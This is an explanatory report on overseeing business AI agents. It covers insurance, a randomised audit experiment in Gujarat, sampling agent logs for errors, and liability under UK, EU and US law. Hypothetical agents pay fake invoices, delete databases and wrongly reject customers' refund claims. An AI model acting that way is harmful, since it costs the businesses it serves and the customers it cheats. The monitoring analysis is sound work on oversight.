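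The kitchen company can't count on the vendor to fill the gap. The law firm Honigman notes that most AI vendors cap their liability at 12 months of fees, which for an agent costing $600 a month is $7,200. The company's own insurance may not help either, because E&O policies protect the companies that supply technology. A certificate showing that the MSP has E&O insurance doesn't establish that the policy covers work on AI agents. Before signing, the kitchen company should therefore ask the MSP for the policy's wording, including any AI exclusion, and for the insurer's written confirmation that "professional services" include configuring and monitoring AI agents.

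Insurers may end up checking the overseers. Jennifer Gilligan, president of the MSP IntegraMSP, told Channel Dive that insurers already ask at renewal whether a company uses AI and has a policy on acceptable use. A company can easily answer those questions without overseeing its agents. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence about AI risk, said that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. They may continue until they can tell a well-run agent from a badly run one.

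Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. An overseer that pays for the errors it misses has a much stronger reason to look for them than an MSP whose contract limits damages to a year's fees. But it also has a reason to block harmless payments and dispute claims. Harbor has raised $10 million, which would cover 250 losses of $40,000 if it spent the money on nothing else. One bad model update could cause that many losses in a morning, so a client would need to know whether a larger insurer backs Harbor's promise to pay.

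## An experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditors

Most of the evidence so far shows how overseers behave under existing payment rules. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed the rules for about half of a group of factories and measured whether their auditors became more truthful. The experiment covered the audit years 2009 and 2010. The auditors were people measuring pollution, and no AI agents or other automation were involved. But because the new rules were assigned to factories at random, the experiment provides the best evidence available on how to keep a paid overseer honest.

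### When plants chose their own auditors

A 1996 court order required many of Gujarat's most polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

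Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements. Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, so an honest one risked losing business.

### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The 240 plants in the control group kept the old system. The other 233 got a new one with four parts:

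- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
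- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the college staff also made unannounced measurements at a sample of control plants, which allowed the researchers to compare false reporting under the two systems. The percentages below follow from their estimates for all pollutants together:

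| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Repeat measurements within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings for this pollutant fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. This bunching was less common under the new system but did not disappear.

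Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms.

### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, reports a 28% reduction.

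Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the small drop in air pollution could be due to chance. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty control plants. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. This is probably because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

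### Which part worked?

The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the individual changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. That would have required one group with only random assignment of auditors, another with only central payment, and so on, and 473 plants were too few for that.

The parts also depend on each other. If a central fund pays auditors but plants still choose them, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment without checks lets an auditor collect the fee and invent the readings. The higher fee was not enough by itself either. It gave auditors about 21,000 rupees more than the old price, but the researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000, so an auditor who expected no checks would have made more money by not doing it.

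The experiment provides some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants in that system fell during the previous year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Accuracy pay probably helped, but the new year also brought new auditor assignments and more participating firms. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors reported more accurately at control plants after learning that measurements could be repeated there too.

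An Italian reform comes closer to testing random assignment alone. Mayors used to choose the auditors who checked their town's budget. From late 2012, as each auditor's term ended, officials drew the replacement at random, while the rules on pay stayed the same. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that had already switched with towns whose auditor's term had not yet ended. Towns with randomly chosen auditors improved their budget surpluses by 8% and repaid 9% more debt, mainly by collecting more property tax.

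These results measure the towns' finances, not the auditors' honesty. The reform also brought in many new auditors and practically ended reappointments, so it changed more than how auditors were matched to towns. Italian auditors already had to send their reports to a national audit court, which could act on them. Random assignment can evidently help without a new payment system, but the Italian evidence doesn't show that it works when nobody checks the auditors.

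Gujarat adopted the system across the state in 2015, using software to assign the auditors. According to the research funder 3ie, this was possible partly because everyone involved, including the industries and the auditors, agreed that the old system had failed. Such agreement is unusual. In Italy, for example, large towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee in 2019.

The national environmental audit rules issued by India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment of auditors, but leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also mention audits that companies commission for their own projects. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports experts' view that the scheme's integrity will depend on the auditors' independence. As of late May 2026, the National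 Productivity Council, which runs the scheme, had not opened applications for auditors, so there are no results yet.

### Who wants the truth about an AI agent?

In Gujarat, the plant paid for the audit while people downstream suffered from the pollution, so the plant had a reason to prefer a false report. The owner of the furniture company bears the losses from the agent's mistakes and wants an overseer who finds them, so there is no similar conflict of interest to fix by taking away the owner's right to choose and pay that overseer.

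The owner can still learn from the price of the Gujarat audits. If a month's checks take ten hours and the specialist's time costs $60 an hour, a $500 fee doesn't cover them. The plants may have known they were paying for worthless reports, but the owner could buy one by accident. A specialist who also set up the agent has a reason to hide their own mistakes, so repeat checks are useful even when the client wants the truth.

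The experiment applies more directly when the vendor pays the overseer. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. These evaluators assess the company's models and safety practices instead of supervising one customer's agent, but an evaluator who wants to keep the contract faces the same temptation as a Gujarat auditor. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. That rule is sensible but probably not sufficient, since Gujarat's auditors didn't need to own shares in a plant to report in its favor.

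Another close match is a business whose agent can harm other people. Suppose the furniture company's agent also decides refund claims, and each month it wrongly rejects ten claims worth $80 each. The company keeps $800 that it owes its customers, who are in the same position as the people downstream. A specialist whom the company chose and paid would have to report an error that benefits the company. The audit that Publicis commissioned carried the opposite risk, because a competitor of the audited platform chose the auditor and might have preferred a harsh report.

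### What the new system would look like for agents

For the refund agent, a regulator, insurer or industry body could keep a list of qualified reviewers and draw one at random. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a proposal for AI audits, favours having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. The furniture company could still hire any specialist to configure the agent and monitor it daily, because the random draw would apply only to the reviewer who checks the records for the customers.

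Choosing reviewers at random might be harder for the AI companies themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced AI hold equity in the companies that build it. Excluding these experts would shrink the pool, and a random draw offers less protection when the pool is a handful of firms that all hope to work for the same vendor.

Businesses or vendors would pay into the fund, and the fund would pay the reviewer. Unlike the fees of some managed service providers and ad agencies, the reviewer's fee must not rise with the agent's usage or advertising budget. It could depend on the number of logs reviewed (each log records what the agent did on one task), as long as the fund, not the reviewer, sets that number. The reviewer would then earn the same whether its findings about the refund agent were good or bad.

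A reviewer on a fixed fee still gains by skimming, so somebody must check the reviewer's work. One method is to have a second person review a sample of the same logs. This is easier than rechecking a factory in Gujarat, where pollution could change between the two visits and factories knew the audit dates in advance. A log stays the same if the vendor and the business can't edit it, and advance notice of a review doesn't let anyone change last month's refunds. The other method is to plant errors for the reviewer to find, but these cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought of, while a second reviewer might find others.

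### How many logs to recheck

Suppose a reviewer has passed thousands of logs, and 2% of them contain an error the reviewer missed. The chance that one randomly chosen log has no missed error is 0.98, and the chance that n of them have none is 0.98 multiplied by itself n times. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed error, the second person needs enough logs that

1 − 0.98ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3

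So 149 logs are enough. The table shows how the number changes with the share of faulty logs, assuming four minutes per log:

| Logs with a missed error | Logs to recheck | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 4 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 20 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 40 hours |

The calculation assumes that the second person never misses an error. If that person catches only 70% of them, the 149 logs become 213.

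The number of logs to recheck hardly depends on the total, so small businesses pay more per log. If the furniture company's agent handles only 200 refund claims a month and four of the logs contain a missed error, the second person must recheck 105 logs, more than half. At $60 an hour, that costs $420. But a reviewer with 40 such clients has 8,000 logs a month, and rechecking about 149 of them is enough to test the reviewer. That costs roughly $600, or $15 per client. This sample can show whether the reviewer misses errors, but it includes only three or four logs from each client, too few to reveal much about any one company's agent.

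A single missed error shouldn't be grounds for dismissing a reviewer. A much better reviewer, who misses an error in only 0.5% of logs, would still have a 53% chance of missing at least one error in 149 logs.

Paying reviewers for accuracy has a similar problem when the samples are small. Suppose the fund plants 20 errors for each of two reviewers, one of whom typically catches 70% and the other 60%. About one time in five, the weaker reviewer will catch more errors and collect the bonus. Gujarat's scheme reduced this problem by averaging many readings for each auditor and using only three pay levels.

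### What independence costs

The most serious drawback is lost knowledge of the client. Any outsider may miss errors that the owner would spot, and a newly drawn reviewer has had no time to learn the business. In the Italian study, Vannutelli found that random assignment helped more when the auditors had more expertise, which suggests that auditors need knowledge as well as independence.

Longer assignments would spread out the cost of learning a client's business. Duflo and colleagues suggest them for work such as financial auditing, where it takes time to learn a client's books. If a reviewer needs 20 hours to learn the furniture company's business, at $60 an hour, that costs $100 a month over a one-year assignment but about $33 a month over three years. A longer assignment also gives the reviewer more time to become friendly with the owner, though Italy's randomly chosen auditors served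 three-year terms and the improvement in the towns' finances lasted throughout.

A central system can also delay reviews. According to *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), having a public body appoint private auditors would reduce conflicts of interest but add bureaucracy, which could cause delays and limit the supply of audits. A vendor that updates its model every month can't wait three months for a reviewer. Each extra reviewer also sees customers' names, addresses and complaints, so the fund would need confidentiality rules. A business that can't choose its reviewer also can't easily replace a bad one, which makes the repeat checks more important.

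The extra costs in Gujarat seem to have been worthwhile. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The benefits also depended on a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. Similarly, a reviewer who finds the refund agent cheating customers would need to report it to someone who can make the company repay them.

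## Laws that make a specialist responsible for an automated system

Gujarat's reform worked partly because a regulator could act on what the auditors found. Lawmakers can go further by deciding which company must watch an automated system and what that company owes if it fails to do so. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of licensed operator for cars that drive with nobody in charge. A UK cyber security bill, close to passing in early December 2026, would regulate the larger managed service providers (MSPs). The EU AI Act requires organisations that use certain AI systems to assign competent people to oversee them. In the United States, the learned intermediary doctrine lets a drug maker meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors.

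None of these laws is aimed at agents that order garden benches or pay invoices, but each divides responsibility between a maker, a specialist and a user:

| Law | Who must watch | Who needs a licence | Who pays for harm | What the user still owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicles Act | A licensed operator, on journeys with nobody in charge | The operator; the company behind the self-driving system needs a separate authorisation | The car's insurer first, which can then recover the money | A person in charge must stay fit to drive and take over when the car asks |
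| UK cyber bill | The MSP, for security only | Nobody, but larger MSPs must register | Contracts and courts decide | Whatever the contract leaves to the client |
| EU AI Act | People chosen by the organisation that uses the system | Nobody | National law decides | All the oversight duties, if the user is a business |
| Learned intermediary doctrine | The doctor | The doctor | The doctor if careless; the maker if its warning or product was defective | Very little beyond following the treatment |

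### A licensed operator for cars without a driver

Under the 2024 Act, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to step in. A car that needs constant supervision doesn't qualify, even if it rarely makes mistakes. The Act therefore doesn't rely on a person to catch an error within a second or two.

Each model of self-driving car needs an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer. The entity must show that it is reputable, financially sound and competent, and it stays responsible for how the car drives after the sale. If a software update makes the car worse at spotting cyclists, the entity has to fix it. The government must set safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

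Some of these cars will still need a person who can take the wheel, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge can't be prosecuted for the way it drives, such as when it runs a red light. They must still be sober and have a driving licence. They also keep the duties that don't involve driving, such as insuring the car and making sure that children wear seat belts.

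The immunity can end during a journey. If the car meets something it can't handle, it issues a transition demand, a signal that gives the user-in-charge a set time to take over. Once that time runs out, they are responsible for the driving again, even if they haven't taken over. The car must also be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.

A similar rule would suit the furniture company's ordering agent. Suppose the agent asks the owner at 9 a.m. to approve an unusual order by noon. The owner isn't to blame for what the agent does before noon. If the owner hasn't replied by then, the owner is responsible for the delay, but the agent must still hold the order. This rule is clearer than a general duty to monitor the agent, because everyone can tell from the time who was responsible.

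Other cars will make whole journeys with no user-in-charge. Anyone inside is a passenger and has no duty to oversee the car. A licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, and it must be reputable, financially sound and competent. Running such a car without a licensed operator is an offence. The operator's staff must notice and respond when a car has stopped on a level crossing, for example, but they don't have to watch every car continuously or steer it remotely.

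One company can be both the operator and the authorised entity, but keeping the duties separate still helps show which one wasn't met when something goes wrong. If a car misreads a new road sign, that suggests a fault in the software, which is the entity's responsibility. The operator is probably at fault if a car sits on a crossing for ten minutes because nobody answered its request for help. Vendors and MSPs have no comparable division of duties for AI agents, so each can blame the other.

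Deciding how many cars one person can look after is harder. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, said in 2023 that its cars received remote help 2 to 4% of the time and that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If each of 20 cars needs help 3% of the time, independently of the others, there is a 12% chance at any given moment that at least two need it, so at least one has to wait. If a burst water main confused five cars on the same street, four would have to wait. A licensing authority could require companies to have enough staff for such events. In the earlier example, no such rule stopped the specialist from taking on forty clients.

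Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays people hurt by a car that was driving itself, and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault. Injured people don't have to work out whether the software or the operator failed. Clorox, by contrast, is still in court with its IT provider more than three years after the attack. Under a comparable policy for the kitchen company's invoice agent, the insurer would, within weeks, cover the $40,000 lost to a fake invoice, and could then pursue the vendor or the MSP. Unlike motor insurance, though, cover for AI agents isn't compulsory, and insurers lack the long experience of losses that they have with car crashes.

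The Act also makes it a crime for the entity or the operator to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information. An operator usually knows far more than anyone else about what its system did, so a duty to monitor the system does little good if the operator can hide what it finds. In October 2023, for example, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street, and the company left the dragging out of a report to the federal regulator. Cruise later admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

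Little of this has been tested in practice. The Act depends on detailed regulations, and the government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. Its timetable allowed permits for small pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services from spring 2026. The main authorisation and operator-licensing system is therefore not yet in force in late 2026, and there is no record of whether licensed operators catch more problems than unlicensed ones.

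### Security duties for larger MSPs

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill deals with a danger that the Kaseya attack exposed: a criminal can use one provider's access to reach many clients. The UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025) cites a 2024 British case in which attackers reached the armed forces' payroll through a managed service provider and put the personal data of about 270,000 people at risk.

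A company provides a managed service under the bill if it has a contract to manage a customer's IT systems on an ongoing basis and connects to those systems to do the work. Monitoring counts as management. An MSP that logs in to the kitchen company's accounts system to supervise its invoice agent would probably fit this definition. A company that only installs a system would not, and neither would a software company that only sells a product and occasionally updates it. An ad agency that adjusts bids in a client's Google account probably falls outside too, because it manages the client's advertising rather than its IT.

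The bill leaves out small providers. The UK government's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) put the threshold at 50 employees and €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Solicitors Journal's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* reports a government estimate that the bill will cover a further 900 to 1,100 MSPs. At €500 a month per client, a provider would need about 1,670 clients to reach €10 million in turnover. The specialist in the first section's example has only forty. Most small businesses that hire a local provider may get no direct protection from the bill.

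Despite the size limit, regulators could designate a small MSP as a critical supplier if its failure would seriously disrupt the economy or daily life. That might cover a small firm that looks after a water company, but probably not one that looks after forty shops. An amendment paper for the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* includes a broader proposal from Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, to let the regulator cover any small provider that poses a risk out of proportion to its size. A provider that keeps forty agents with payment permissions behind one password might meet that test.

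Covered MSPs would have to register with the Information Commission, the UK's data protection regulator, and take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to secure the systems they use to provide the service. Registration is much weaker than a licence, because an MSP registers by supplying its name and contact details, without having to show that it is competent.

After a significant incident, the MSP would have 24 hours to notify the regulator and 72 hours to send a full report, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that the MSP would then have to identify the customers who had probably suffered harm and keep them informed. The Kaseya attack began on a Friday, so under these rules an MSP could have waited until it sent its full report on Monday before telling its customers. The kitchen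 company should ask for a quicker warning in its contract.

Reporting rules also work only if companies obey them. The existing regulations cover some digital companies and essential services such as energy and water, and the UK government counted only 13 reported incidents in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021. The numbers were low partly because companies had to report an incident only if it disrupted a service. The bill would add intrusions that haven't yet done visible damage. Under such a rule, an MSP whose control screen was open to an intruder would have had to report before the agents placed any false orders.

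According to the UK government's *Enforcement* (2025), an MSP that neglects its security or doesn't report an incident could be fined up to £17 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for failing to register is £10 million or 2%. Most MSPs would face the fixed limit, because 4% of turnover exceeds £17 million only when turnover is above £425 million. An MSP with a turnover of £12 million could in theory be fined more than its annual sales, although the regulator must keep penalties proportionate and consider what the company did to limit the damage.

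Such a fine could remove a provider's financial reason to skip the checks, which in the Clorox section came from a cap on damages. But the fine is a penalty, so clients would still have to recover their losses under their contracts.

The bill also protects clients only from a narrow kind of failure, the security incident. If the invoice agent pays the full price for a cracked worktop, that isn't a security incident, because nobody has broken in and the MSP's systems are as secure as before. An agent that deletes a client's database is a harder case, because losing data could count as a security incident even without an attacker. Later regulations will set how serious an incident must be before an MSP has to report it.

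Parliament has discussed AI while debating the bill. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes another proposal by Kidron, meant to find out whether the rules for digital services cover chatbots and large language models. In October the government proposed its own amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Detailed rules are to follow after consultation (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). A House of Lords committee nevertheless concluded in November that the bill fell short of the security standards the country needed (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

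The bill had not become law by 5 December 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and rejected one of them by 260 votes to 98, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Lords were due to consider the bill again on 7 December. After it passes, the duties on MSPs will not take effect until further regulations are made, and providers will then have three months to register.

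### The EU AI Act and the meaning of "deployer"

The EU AI Act addresses oversight more directly. It puts its main duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. A deployer is any person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

The oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include those used to choose job applicants or to decide who can have a loan. Neither the furniture company's ordering agent nor the kitchen company's invoice agent is high-risk. But if the kitchen company were in Ireland and used an agent to rank applicants for fitter jobs, that agent would be high-risk.

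Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, watch how it operates, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop it. These abilities fairly closely match the knowledge, observation, control and intervention described in the first section. Under Article 14, the design should also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too much.

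Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep the system's logs for at least six months if it controls them. The article doesn't require the people overseeing the system to hold a licence or pass an exam. A bookkeeper who has watched a training video might be competent enough, but the kitchen company would find out only if a regulator asked.

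The overseers don't have to be the deployer's employees. The Act lets the deployer organise its own resources, so the kitchen company could assign the work to someone at its MSP, but the contract would have to give that person the authority the Act requires. If the MSP's technician sees the agent rejecting every applicant over 50 and has to wait two days for the owner's permission to stop it, the technician lacks that authority, and the company has probably not met its duty.

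It is less clear who the deployer is when an MSP runs the agent. The definition turns on whose authority the system is used under, and the Act doesn't explain how to divide authority between a client and its contractor. EU data protection law has a separate category, the processor, for a company that handles data on a client's instructions. The AI Act has no equivalent for a company that runs an AI system on a client's instructions. Reading the definitions together suggests these answers:

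| Arrangement | Probable role of the kitchen company | Probable role of the MSP |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses the agent and decides whom to interview; the MSP monitors it | Deployer | Contractor, with duties set by the contract |
| The MSP ranks applicants with its own agent and sends the company a shortlist | Customer, though perhaps also a deployer if it sets the criteria | Deployer |
| The MSP sells a high-risk agent under its own brand | Deployer | Provider |
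| The MSP turns a general-purpose agent into one that ranks applicants | Deployer | Provider |

The last row matters most for AI agents. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and a formal assessment before use. An MSP could do this in an afternoon by writing new instructions for a general agent and connecting it to the company's inbox. Configuring the agent is probably an intermediary's most useful work, but in this case it also brings the heaviest obligations. If the company wrote the instructions itself, it could take on those obligations, so it has a good reason to buy a finished recruitment product instead.

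An MSP might try to avoid this by stating in its contract that the client is the deployer. The statement would help show who was meant to be in control, but a regulator could still look at who actually made the decisions. The safest course for the kitchen company is to assume it is a deployer and use the contract to make the MSP do the work. It can then demand compensation if the MSP fails, but it will still be answerable to the regulator.

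A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two, the reverse of the UK bill's rule. If the kitchen company has a turnover of €4 million, the most it could pay is €120,000.

The AI Act doesn't compensate anyone, so a rejected fitter would have to sue under national discrimination law. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026, but it compensates people for harm such as injuries and damaged belongings, so it wouldn't help a business that paid a fake invoice.

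Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety checks under EU law. Until 2 December 2027, a business can use an agent to rank applicants without assigning anyone to oversee it, as Article 26 will require, although discrimination and data protection law already apply.

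### How a doctor can shield a drug maker

The laws so far add duties for the specialist. Under the American learned intermediary doctrine, a specialist's presence can also remove some of the maker's duties.

The maker of a ladder or a lawnmower must warn the person who will use it about dangers that aren't obvious. With prescription drugs and many medical devices, courts in most US states let the maker warn the doctor instead. The doctor knows the patient's history and can weigh the risks, and the patient can't get the drug without a prescription. A federal appeals court gave this rule its name, the learned intermediary doctrine, in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* in 1966.

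The learned intermediary doctrine protects a drug's maker even when the patient was never warned. If the maker gave the doctor an adequate warning and the doctor forgot to mention it, the patient can sue the doctor for malpractice but can't win against the maker for failing to warn. If the warning was inadequate, the patient usually still has to prove that a better one would have made a difference, and the case against the maker can end if the doctor testifies to having known about the risk and says they would have prescribed the drug anyway.

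California's highest court made the second step easier for patients in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case about a device for electroconvulsive therapy. Even if the doctor would still have gone ahead with the treatment, a patient can now meet it by showing that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a reasonable person in the patient's position would then have refused.

The protection has other limits. It covers only warnings, so a maker can still be liable for a badly designed product. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's highest court refused to apply it fully to a contraceptive advertised directly to women, because a company that persuades patients itself can't claim that it can reach them only through doctors. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington State's highest court ruled that the maker of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital that bought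 it as well as the surgeon, because the hospital decided which surgeons could use the robot and how much training they needed.

Courts don't have to extend the doctrine to MSPs, and product liability law rarely covers purely financial losses anyway. But vendors would obviously want a similar rule. Suppose a vendor tells MSPs in a technical bulletin that its agent sometimes pays an invoice twice, and the kitchen company's MSP never passes the warning on. If the bulletin were enough to meet the vendor's duty to warn, the company could claim only against the MSP, whose contract may well cap the damages.

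A related rule for industrial materials is stricter and fits this situation better. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, California's highest court held that a supplier could leave it to a buyer to pass on a warning only if the supplier actually and reasonably relied on that buyer to do so. A vendor that knew many MSPs didn't read its bulletins would have trouble meeting that test. In medicine, the doctor's licence and training are much of what makes such reliance reasonable, but anybody can call themselves an MSP.

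### The argument over medical AI

Medical AI tests whether the doctrine still makes sense when the expert can't fully understand the product. An AI that reads chest scans might perform poorly on patients with an unusual body shape. If the maker knows this and warns the radiologist, just as a drug maker warns doctors on a label, the radiologist can check those scans more carefully. Supporters of the doctrine can fairly say that a doctor who sees the patient is better placed to act on the warning than a software company.

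But often nobody can explain why the AI gave a particular answer, and the maker may not know in advance which patients it will fail. A general warning that the software can make mistakes doesn't help the radiologist decide which scan to recheck. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they have little control over. Applying the doctrine here would give makers a reason to keep a doctor in the process mainly so that the doctor can be sued.

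US device law also rewards this arrangement. Since 2016, some software that advises clinicians has not counted as a medical device, provided the clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. This exemption is less sensible if clinicians have forty seconds per patient and click "accept" without doing the review.

The law can also push doctors to agree with the AI. In a 2021 study, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to act as jurors and judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, jurors judged doctors more favourably for following it than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended something unusual, doctors got no similar protection for rejecting it and giving standard care. The participants read short written scenarios, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate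 together. Still, a doctor who expects jurors to react this way has less reason to overrule the AI, even when the doctor's own judgement is better.

Legal scholars disagree about who should bear more of the cost. Price, Gerke and Cohen pointed out in 2019 that malpractice law encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which avoids risk but wastes much of what a good system could add. Mello and Guha advised hospitals in 2024 to use their bargaining power to get better liability terms from AI companies. Making hospitals responsible is plausible because they choose the software, see its results across thousands of patients and can afford to test it. A single radiologist or furniture company has none of these advantages.

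Some AI makers accept liability when no specialist reviews the system's output. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system, now sold by Digital Diagnostics, that detects eye disease in people with diabetes without an eye specialist reading the images. The company carries malpractice insurance for it. The American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous medical AI should accept liability for its failures and misdiagnoses. Buyers can ask a vendor whether it would accept the same liability if the customer had no specialist. A vendor that refuses may be relying on the specialist to take the blame for errors as well as to catch them.

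### What a licence would have to test

Of the specialists in these four laws, only the driverless-car operator and the doctor need a licence. An MSP in Britain will have to register if it is large enough, and an overseer under the EU AI Act only has to satisfy the deployer. Licensing would let a regulator remove a bad overseer from the market. That would address a problem seen among US financial advisers, whom firms often rehired despite records of misconduct.

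Licensing would also make overseers more expensive. A 2015 review by the Obama White House reported that occupational licensing had raised prices by 3 to 16% in the studies it covered, and that most research had not found that it improved quality. An increase of that size would add $15 to $80 to a $500 monthly fee. In the first section's example, each percentage point added to the overseer's chance of catching an error is worth $20 a month to the furniture company, so licensing would pay for itself if it raised that chance by 0.75 to 4 points, depending on the fee increase. The review's findings suggest that an ordinary licence might not achieve even this small gain.

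A regulator could plant errors in the logs of a few clients each year and suspend overseers who miss too many. A written exam would test the wrong thing, since experience with AI agents didn't help the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* find hidden defects. The regulator could also copy the financial test for driverless-car operators. An MSP would then have to show that it could compensate all its clients after one bad update, through insurance or otherwise. Many small MSPs couldn't, and would have to take on fewer clients, buy more insurance or leave the business. If they left, their clients would have fewer specialists to choose from, and some owners would go back to watching their agents themselves.
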